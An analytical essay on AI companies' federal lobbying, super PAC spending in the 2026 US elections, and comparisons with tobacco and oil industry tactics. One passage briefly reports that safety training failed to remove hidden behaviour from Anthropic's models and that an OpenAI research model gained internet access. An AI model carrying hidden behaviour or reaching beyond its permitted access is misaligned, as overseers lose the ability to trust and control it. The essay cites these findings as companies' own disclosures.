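AI companies and their investors also paid for influence, first through lobbyists and then through election spending. US law requires them to disclose much of this spending, which gives a rough measure of how hard they tried. This doesn't show whether they believed their own arguments, because someone who sincerely thinks a law would let China take the lead in AI has as much reason to pay a lobbyist as someone who only fears for profits.

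### What the filings record

Organisations that lobby the federal government file a report every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, gives a single figure for spending, $890,000, and names four lobbyists. It lists the institutions they contacted, including both houses of Congress and the White House, and broad topics such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright".

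The form does not require companies to state their position, so OpenAI's report would look the same whether it lobbied for a licensing agency or against one. The form also doesn't divide spending by topic. According to ProPublica, filers round to the nearest $10,000 and need not report very small amounts, and some include spending on state lobbying or other legal work.

Some of the most influential contacts never appear in lobbying filings. Altman called for a licensing agency in May 2023, months before OpenAI filed its first lobbying report. According to Bloomberg Law, the company did no federal lobbying before the last quarter of that year. The Center for AI Policy notes that for a time OpenAI influenced policy through visits and testimony by Altman and his colleagues.

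Published totals for OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2023, its first year of lobbying, conflict. Ithildin, an unofficial tracking site that uses OpenAI's own quarterly reports, lists $260,000, all from the last quarter. The Center for AI Policy gives $380,000 and mentions outside lobbying firms. OpenAI had hired DLA Piper, which began work in October, and Akin Gump, whose registration took effect on 21 November. Such firms file their own reports, and their fees probably account for the extra $120,000.

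The lower figure is safer because adding outside firms' reports to OpenAI's may count the same money twice. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include what it pays outside firms in its own total. The same problem affects the totals for 2023 to 2025. The Revolving Door Project puts OpenAI's spending at $5.01 million, which matches the company's own reports, while Ithildin adds three outside firms and gets about $6.95 million.

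| Company | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 (2023) | $2.99 million (2025) |
| Anthropic | $280,000 (2023) | $720,000 (2024) |
| Nvidia | $640,000 (2024) | $4.9 million (2025) |
| Microsoft | $8.5 million or more (2023) | about $9 million (2024) |
| Google | about $11 million (2023) | about $13 million (2024) |
| Meta | about $19 million (2023) | over $20 million (2024) |

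OpenAI's figures are sums of its quarterly reports. Nvidia's come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the rest come from PowerMap (2026), another unofficial site. Trackers give different totals for the largest companies, so the table rounds them. PowerMap puts Microsoft's 2023 spending at $8.5 million, but a news article that Espiritdescali reposted cites a figure of more than $10 million from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money.

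OpenAI and Anthropic lobby mostly about AI, so the growth in their lobbying spending is some evidence of increased lobbying on AI policy. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on competition law, privacy, taxes and other issues, and outsiders cannot tell how much of their spending went to AI. In 2023, those three companies and Amazon each spent far more on lobbying than any group campaigning on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which later sponsored SB 1047, spent $80,000 that year.

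Nvidia increased its lobbying spending more than sevenfold in a year. Its interest was unusually clear because export controls had cost it an estimated $50 billion in Chinese sales. President Trump relaxed the controls in July 2025 and lifted the ban that December. The effect of the lobbying is hard to isolate, because Huang had also met Trump several times and Sacks already favoured selling chips to China.

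### A quarter of all lobbyists

For its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), the consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. It found that 1,332 people had lobbied on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025. Their share of all federal lobbyists rose from 11 to 26 per cent.

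The count includes every lobbyist who mentioned the subject at least once in a year, so someone who spent one afternoon on AI counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen did not search for data centres for its 2024 report, so that report's figures for the same years are lower and should not be combined with the new ones in one series. The change in method explains little of the growth, however, because 90 per cent of the lobbyists in the 2025 count had mentioned AI by name.

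Many of their clients were not AI companies. Of the 1,024 organisations that lobbied on these issues in 2025, about 200 were in software and related services. Many of the others were in health care, finance, media, manufacturing and defence. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51. The count would include a hospital chain that wants the government to pay for AI diagnosis or a union that wants stricter rules, though businesses and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring.

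Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their count cannot establish that. Congress passed no general AI law in those years, though it often fails to pass laws. Lobbyists also follow legislation, so a rise in AI bills would bring more of them to Washington whether or not they succeeded. In 2025, the busiest year in the count, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted.

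Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from lobbying on AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. Sludge (2026) reported that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying that year, but this total covers all subjects. The two sums overlap because the companies hire the firms, and it is not possible to tell from either sum what the lobbyists asked for.

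### How much evidence the submissions carried

Lobbyists' meetings are private, but federal agencies also ask for written comments before making rules, and they publish most of them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evidence those comments contained. It covered 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. It excluded form letters and anything shorter than two pages, which removed most comments by private individuals.

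The researchers used a language model to find every source that a comment cited, and tested its accuracy against documents they had marked up by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenter, with adjustments for the length of each comment, the subject and the habits of organisations that comment often. Their estimates imply roughly these numbers of citations in a comment of typical length:

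| Who commented | Citations |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more sources than businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, for example, took its count of 781 state bills from a news site. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited laws and court cases over three times as often as businesses did, but did not cite significantly more research.

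Some scholars had feared that companies would overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies could check. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own research. When they did, about 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 38 per cent for universities, though the researchers treated this difference as a lead for further study.

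"Business" here means any firm that commented, from an AI developer to a small company describing its own experience, so the result doesn't measure OpenAI or Google specifically. The number of citations is also a poor measure of their quality, since one good study is better evidence than ten links to news stories. Tran and colleagues did not record whether a comment supported or opposed regulation, so they can't say whether opponents offered less evidence than supporters. They also couldn't measure the comments' effect, because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule. Still, businesses, which often call for evidence-based policy, supplied less evidence in these comments than the organisations they were arguing with.

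### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

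Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It promises to fight any policy that would hold back innovation, "enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep people from enjoying AI's benefits, according to the mission statement quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). These are three common arguments against restricting AI, and the statement gives no evidence for them.

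Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission, while an offshoot called Build American AI does not disclose its donors, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

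Meta set up its own political action committees. By June 2026 it had put $45 million into American Tech Excellence and $20 million into a California committee, neither of which had spent anything yet. Two smaller ones, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, worked on state races. Altogether, Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million.

The opposing network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the non-profit could not be used on elections. This condition has limited effect, because the gifts can free up the group's other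 money for campaigns. Public First Action had also received $30 million from undisclosed sources.

Andreessen had been writing since 2023 that slowing AI would cause deaths, and his $25 million contribution could reflect either that belief or his financial interest as an investor in AI companies. Amodei's $1 million could also reflect either conviction or financial interest, since he warns about AI and runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

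### What the advertisements said

Voters heard very little of this argument. Political Bytes (2026), summarising news coverage from February, reported that both networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI and focused instead on immigration and health care. In Illinois, for example, they praised Democratic candidates for voting for the Affordable Care Act. By June, the committees had bland names and their advertisements had generic text (News Times, 2026).

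Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. It called him a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, and came closest when it praised his support for investment in technology to "defeat China". The claim about China was evidently the easiest argument against restricting AI to put into a television advertisement, since claims about delayed cures or capability overhangs would have taken longer to explain.

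One exception was an advertisement that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran in Kansas in the autumn. It promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group spent $81,000 on the race, and the candidate it supported lost.

A political campaign can press legislators for a policy without asking voters to support it. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. The analyst Adam Kovacevich told Fortune (2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First signaled that it would support them. But advertisements about immigration provide no evidence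 that voters agree with either network about AI.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat.

Published figures for this race differ because they cover different groups. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counts nearly $19 million in support from three AI-focused committees. Sledge gives a combined $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, somewhat less than Stan's figure. In all three accounts, Bores's AI-focused supporters outspent his AI-focused opponents, by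 at least three to two and perhaps by more than two to one.

Bores lost anyway, to Micah Lasher. The result kept Leading the Future's chief opponent out of Congress, but nobody can show that the group's money caused his defeat. The field was crowded, and more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. The result also did little for the industry's position, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

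Elsewhere, nearly all the candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries. According to a CNBC count that summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won.

A group can easily achieve results like these by backing candidates who would have won anyway. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake did this, winning all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group may still have reasons to give money to a safe candidate, who will remember it after the election, but the victory is not evidence that the money persuaded anyone.

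### The November results

Leading the Future spent cautiously after the primaries. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and about $10 million by the end, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

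The totals in news reports range from $37 million to $250 million. Most of the difference comes from when each count was made and what it includes. For example, WYSU (2026) cited an OpenSecrets figure for congressional races alone, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combined the AI and cryptocurrency industries' spending.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
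|---|---|---|
| over $37 million | The two AI networks, up to June | News Times |
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs in congressional races, up to the summer | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | The two AI networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, whole campaign | White |

The last two rows fit together. White puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, and $79 million from AI brings the sum to $249 million.

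Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, OpenSecrets found about $75 million in Leading the Future's federal filings. The larger figure includes affiliated groups, some of which may not report to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

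The network's largest expenditure in a competitive general election supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her, by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

White found that in the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The losing total mainly reflects spending by cryptocurrency groups, which spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. According to White's race-by-race figures, AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing side. More than half of that went to Graham, and nearly $1 million of it came from Public First, which backed a losing Republican in Alabama.

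Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", with some reason. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican with $1.6 million in support from groups that favour AI regulation, and in North Carolina a Republican whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

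But Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most of the Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost, as Stan notes. Many of them would have lost in the national swing to the Democrats even if AI companies had spent nothing. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. That anger was more about local buildings than about safety tests for frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about laws like SB 53.

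Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results support him if the aim was to win competitive seats, but it is harder to tell whether the spending frightened legislators. It did not frighten all of them, since Trahan and Obernolte kept working on their federal safety bill after Bores lost. But filings and election results would not show whether a legislator decided against sponsoring an AI bill after watching that primary.

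## The charge that the argument is a tactic, and the comparison with tobacco and oil

Many critics of the AI industry charge that companies and investors chose their arguments against regulation, about lost lives, China and stifled innovation, to influence legislators, and would have made them whatever the evidence showed. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, argue that technology companies are acting as tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies did when they denied harm, distorted evidence, delayed oversight and said that accountability would cripple innovation.

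The charge can mean that a company is lying, or that its executives sincerely believe something convenient and the company pays to spread it without checking whether it is true. To prove a lie, a critic has to show what the speaker knew, but to prove the second charge, it is enough to show that the company's claims keep matching its interests, which is true of most lobbying.

Critics sometimes overstate their evidence too. Jones and Sunderland quote Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, who told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". Kendall was describing how Facebook made its product addictive, but they present the quote as an admission about political tactics.

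### Hirschman's three arguments

Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) identifies three arguments that recurred in reactions against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state. The *perversity* argument is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. The *futility* argument is that it will change nothing important. The *jeopardy* argument is that it will do too much harm, above all by endangering something that earlier reformers had won. Hirschman thought opponents argue this way when the public shares the reformers' goal, because it lets them endorse the goal and attack only the means.

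Tobacco companies made all three arguments. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 studies of how the industry fought taxes and marketing rules. Nine sources recorded the argument that a policy would be counterproductive, eight that it would not work, and ten that it would reduce sales or jobs in the wider economy. The arguments against restricting AI fall into the same categories.

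| Argument | Tobacco | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | Plain packaging makes cigarettes a "forbidden fruit" | A pause creates an overhang and then a dangerous jump in ability |
| Futility | The policy will not reduce smoking | If American developers stop, Chinese ones will build the same systems |
| Jeopardy | Tobacco rules threaten jobs and smokers' civil rights | A worldwide halt needs an authority strong enough to become a tyranny |

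The claim about China can belong in two rows. It is a futility argument when the speaker means that dangerous AI will arrive anyway, and a jeopardy argument when the speaker fears that the United States will lose its lead.

Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue both that a reform will backfire and that it will have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Tobacco companies came close to contradicting themselves in this way when they argued that a tax would not reduce smoking but would ruin cigarette sellers. Opponents of AI laws could more easily combine the two arguments, because a law can burden developers without making their models safer.

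Readers who recognise a stock argument know what to check, but the argument can still be right. Hirschman's first example is Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy and military violence. Within a few years France had gone through the Terror, and Napoleon took power soon afterwards. Hirschman called the perversity argument "devastating (if true)" and noted that progressives use it too when they are out of power. His 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, also covers stock arguments used by reformers, including the warning that failure to act will lead to disaster. The 2023 pause letter makes an argument of that kind.

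*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows how to argue properly that regulation can have a perverse effect. It models a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular field. If the standard is weak and binds only the second company, the finished product can end up less safe than it would be with no standard. A plausible reason is that the first company leaves the safety work to the second, which must meet the standard. In the model, suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and better.

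This is only a model, but readers can inspect its assumptions, and its result is awkward for parts of the industry. Andrew Ng and Mistral's chief executive wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and in this game a weak version of that policy is the one that backfires.

### What tobacco and oil companies did

In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research that linked smoking to cancer. John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Early in 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", accepting a basic responsibility for public health, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Jones and Sunderland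 write that much of the research the industry funded avoided the health effects of tobacco or looked for other causes of disease, with one line of work blaming pet birds for lung cancer.

When scientists turned to second-hand smoke in the 1980s, tobacco companies tried to slow regulators down. Philip Morris had a strategy it called "sand in the gears", which Landman and Glantz (2009) say delayed an Environmental Protection Agency risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The company also planned to conceal its role by having others speak for it. In a 1989 document that Ulucanlar and colleagues quote, it wrote that it would need to "talk in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists, businessmen and "the smoker".

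The tobacco industry also promoted weak laws to block strong ones. *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* (Snow, 2024) describes three steps. As cities began to ban smoking in restaurants and public places, tobacco companies first persuaded states to adopt mild laws that allowed smoking sections, and 17 states had them by 1995. The companies then complained in newspaper articles that a "patchwork of local laws is no way to fight smoking". Finally, they asked for preemption, so that a weak state or federal law would override the strong local ones. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that preemption had always been the industry's first priority. The industry won preemption in many states but never in Congress.

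Voluntary codes served a similar purpose. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco got the government to replace a planned law with a voluntary advertising code. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company as evidence that the industry knew voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them to keep out compulsory rules.

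The companies and their allies also predicted economic harm. *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* recounts that casinos that had worked with the tobacco industry said smoke-free rules in New Orleans and Baton Rouge would damage the economy and tax revenue. Restaurant owners had heard similar warnings for years. In 2003 Michelle Scollo and three colleagues reviewed the research on smoke-free restaurants and bars and found that the best-designed studies showed no loss of sales or jobs.

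Oil companies used many of the same methods. From the 1970s Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, paid for opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared those pieces with the company's own papers. The company accepted that people were warming the climate in about 80 per cent of the internal documents where it took a position, but expressed doubt in about 80 per cent of the newspaper pieces where it took one. The historian Benjamin Franta later showed that the industry had also paid economic consultants for decades to estimate the cost of climate policies. The consultants' models tended to overstate the costs and leave out the benefits of avoiding climate change.

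### How closely AI fits

| Tactic | Tobacco and oil | AI | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of economic harm | Lost jobs, sales and tax revenue | Up to 713,000 lost American jobs | Close |
| Preemption | "Patchwork" of local smoking laws | "Patchwork" of state AI laws | Close |
| Voluntary codes | Advertising codes in place of laws | Self-regulation in Europe, voluntary testing in the United States | Close in form |
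| Speaking through others | Paid scientists and smokers' groups | Start-ups, and groups with undisclosed donors | Partial |
| Weak model laws | Mild smoking laws in 17 states | Mild privacy laws, but few signs of this for frontier AI | Weak |
| Research to create doubt | Industry research committee | Company-funded research, some of it reporting dangers | Weak |
| Denial of the danger | For decades | Many company leaders warned of it | Mostly absent |
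| Private knowledge that public claims were false | Millions of documents | None known about claims against AI laws | Not shown |

The economic predictions are the closest match. The US Chamber of Commerce's job figures, like the oil industry's cost studies, came from models that left out the benefits of regulation. But the Chamber's figures were based on a published assumption, and nobody has shown that the people who used the figures knew they were wrong.

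The parallel on preemption is nearly as close, and extends to the word "patchwork". The shared word does not prove copying, since any national company that faces different state rules is likely to complain about them. Snow's account of deliberately weak model laws concerns privacy, where an Amazon lobbyist supplied the text of a Virginia law passed in 2021. By contrast, legislators who wanted to regulate AI wrote the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and companies then negotiated weaker versions.

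SB 813, a California bill of 2025, was a better candidate for a weak AI law. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, it would have let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in court. That description is harsh, because state-approved private bodies would have issued the certificates, much as in Dean Ball's plan. But as with that plan, the certifiers might have been too lenient.

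AI companies' handling of research partly supports the comparison with tobacco. Jones and Sunderland cite a Reuters report that reviewers at Google told researchers to change at least three AI papers to avoid casting the company's technology in a bad light. One manager told the researchers on another paper to "strike a positive tone". This resembles what tobacco companies did to their scientists. But frontier developers have also published evidence against their own products, whereas tobacco companies did not announce in the 1950s that their cigarettes gave mice cancer. Anthropic reported that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour from its models, and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that a research model had gained access to the internet.

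The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also warned of the danger themselves, signing the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. By contrast, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Andreessen and Yann LeCun did publicly dismiss the risk of extinction, but that would be dishonest only if they privately believed in it, and nothing suggests that either man did.

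The products differ as well. *The perils of ignoring history*, an earlier comparison of the food and tobacco industries, concluded that they differed in important ways but had responded to criticism in significantly similar ways. The same is true of the AI and tobacco industries. Cigarettes kill many of their users and have almost no benefits, so it takes only modest evidence to justify a law that reduces smoking. AI has large benefits, and the estimates of its catastrophic risk come from modelling. Even if AI companies had copied every tactic in the table, the case for a particular AI law would still depend on what the law does.

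### The documents

For decades, people suspected tobacco companies of lying but couldn't prove it. In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand secret documents to a researcher, and from 1998 the companies' legal settlement with 46 states released millions more (Smith and McDaniel 2016, a commentary on *The Policy Dystopia Model*). By 2016 the archive of these documents held more than 14 million, and researchers had published over 800 studies based on them.

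The US government used such documents to sue the companies for fraud. The companies replied that their public statements were good-faith opinions, and the Department of Justice argued that this was false. After a nine-month trial in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She found that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", suppressed research and destroyed documents. In a passage reproduced in *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), she wrote that one of their aims was "to avoid regulation which they viewed as harmful".

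Kessler required evidence for each claim of bad faith. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

No comparable documents seem to have surfaced about the case against AI regulation. The closest is OpenAI's 2022 paper to European officials, which TIME published. In it, OpenAI privately asked for lighter duties, but those requests did not contradict Altman's later proposal to license much more powerful models.

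In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should therefore do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was making Hirschman's futility argument in private, to a man who already shared his fears. He may have been wrong, and the argument certainly suited his plans, but the email suggests that he did not invent it for legislators.

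Documents about other products are more damaging. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* notes that a court filing unsealed in November 2025 accused Meta of tolerating widespread sex trafficking on Instagram. Earlier that year, several Meta whistleblowers said managers and lawyers had shut down research into harm to children. These allegations concern social media and virtual reality, but Meta also builds frontier models and fought laws on them, so legislators have a reason to check what the company tells them.

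The lack of documents about AI lobbying is only weak evidence of good faith. Forty years passed between the founding of the tobacco companies' research committee and the first big leak, and ChatGPT had been available for only four years by the end of 2026. If AI companies were privately admitting that their warnings about regulation were false, outsiders would probably not know yet.

### Counting capture in the news

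The most systematic attempt to document the industry's influence is the 2026 study by Birhane and colleagues. They define regulatory capture broadly, as the ways powerful companies influence, manipulate or undermine the authorities that oversee them. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news reports, and combined their findings with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They produced a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups. The mechanisms include lobbying, political donations, officials moving to companies they used to regulate, speculative studies, ignoring existing laws and "playing victim".

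The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 came from searches for coverage of AI policy around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU AI Act, and from a sample of Reuters stories. They found 249 instances of capture in 89 of the articles.

They also recorded the reasons that people in the articles gave against regulation. Forty-nine articles contained at least one.

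| Reason given | All 100 articles | 25 from the experts' collection | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

The figures depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Each reason appeared about two to three times as often in the experts' collection, which they built from stories about capture, as in the Reuters articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The Reuters column is therefore the better guide to ordinary news, though it reflects only one agency's reporting. It also measures what journalists chose to report, which may differ from what companies said most often.

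Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not settle. Because they agreed so little at first, another team using the same definitions might well have reached a total quite different from 249.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law. It also doesn't test whether the reasons people gave were true. An executive who complained of inconsistent rules would get the same label whether or not the rules clashed, and by 2026 state laws on companion chatbots did differ. The researchers also didn't count the stock arguments for regulation, so the study can't show whether opponents of regulation relied on set phrases more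 than supporters did. The study is good evidence that "regulation stifles innovation" was a common claim in AI news, but it cannot show that the claim was a tactic.

### The same charge against the people who warn about AI

Opponents of regulation also accused the other side of arguing tactically. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 explanation of why some regulations attract unlikely allies. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous. The bootleggers, who he thought usually win, are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free open-source models.

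In October 2023 Ng said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which is inconsistent with trying to protect a company's sales.

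These accusers had interests too. Andreessen invested in AI start-ups, Ng backed them through his own fund, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. Yandle's theory also assumes that some campaigners are sincere, so even if it is right about Altman, it gives no reason to dismiss Hinton.

Other critics think companies warned of extinction to *avoid* regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies draw attention away from present harm by talking about the future, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research into it. He notes that official American and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning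 and praising voluntary rules. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist quoted by Sætra and Danaher, called the 2023 extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real target was the EU AI Act.

Kayser-Bril's dates show that the subject changed, but he is guessing why. He writes that "perhaps" executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but that "more likely" they saw that the story worked. One of his stronger points is that executives who signed the March 2023 pause letter did not pause. Musk founded xAI that same month. But the signers may have been willing to pause only if their rivals did too.

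The outcome in Brussels only partly fits his theory. The final AI Act kept its duties for software that judges job applicants or borrowers, and added new ones for the most powerful models because of the risks he considers a distraction. The later code of practice, however, made developers assess catastrophic risks but left assessing the risk of discrimination optional, which is the kind of displacement he feared.

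Andreessen thinks the companies gave their warnings because they wanted regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they gave the same warnings to escape it. Both can be right if a company seeks light rules for the products it already sells and strict rules for powerful future models, since the strict rules would hinder its rivals. OpenAI's requests in 2022 and 2023 fit that description, but they also fit a sincere belief that GPT-3 was harmless and its successors would be dangerous.

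OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which would have bound only the largest developers. That counts against the idea that the company mainly wanted rules to keep out competitors. The AI Now Institute concludes instead that OpenAI's support for regulation had been superficial, since it went from calling rules "essential" to fighting a safety bill within fifteen months. This explanation fits the record better, although the institute calls the bill "minor" when it could have stopped the release of a model.

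Sætra and Danaher separate the question of how large a risk is from the political effects of talking about it. A warning about extinction might be correct and still draw attention away from discrimination, and a company might raise it for that reason. They compare this to a chemical company that faces both spills today and the eventual end of its business, and can plan for both.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

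Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a more careful version of the charge, arguing that safety work can help a company resist regulation even when the work is useful and the people doing it are sincere. Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities.

Companies describe such tests as rigorous when they explain why their voluntary safety policies are reliable. In these policies, developers promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. But companies also call the science of testing "nascent" when they explain why governments should hold back. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare the effect to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire. Voluntary tests take the place of tests that governments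 might otherwise have required.

The two claims are partly compatible, because a company can revise a doubtful test within a month, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad one written into law. But if tests are too immature to put into law, they are also too immature to reassure the public. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks without prescribing a testing method.

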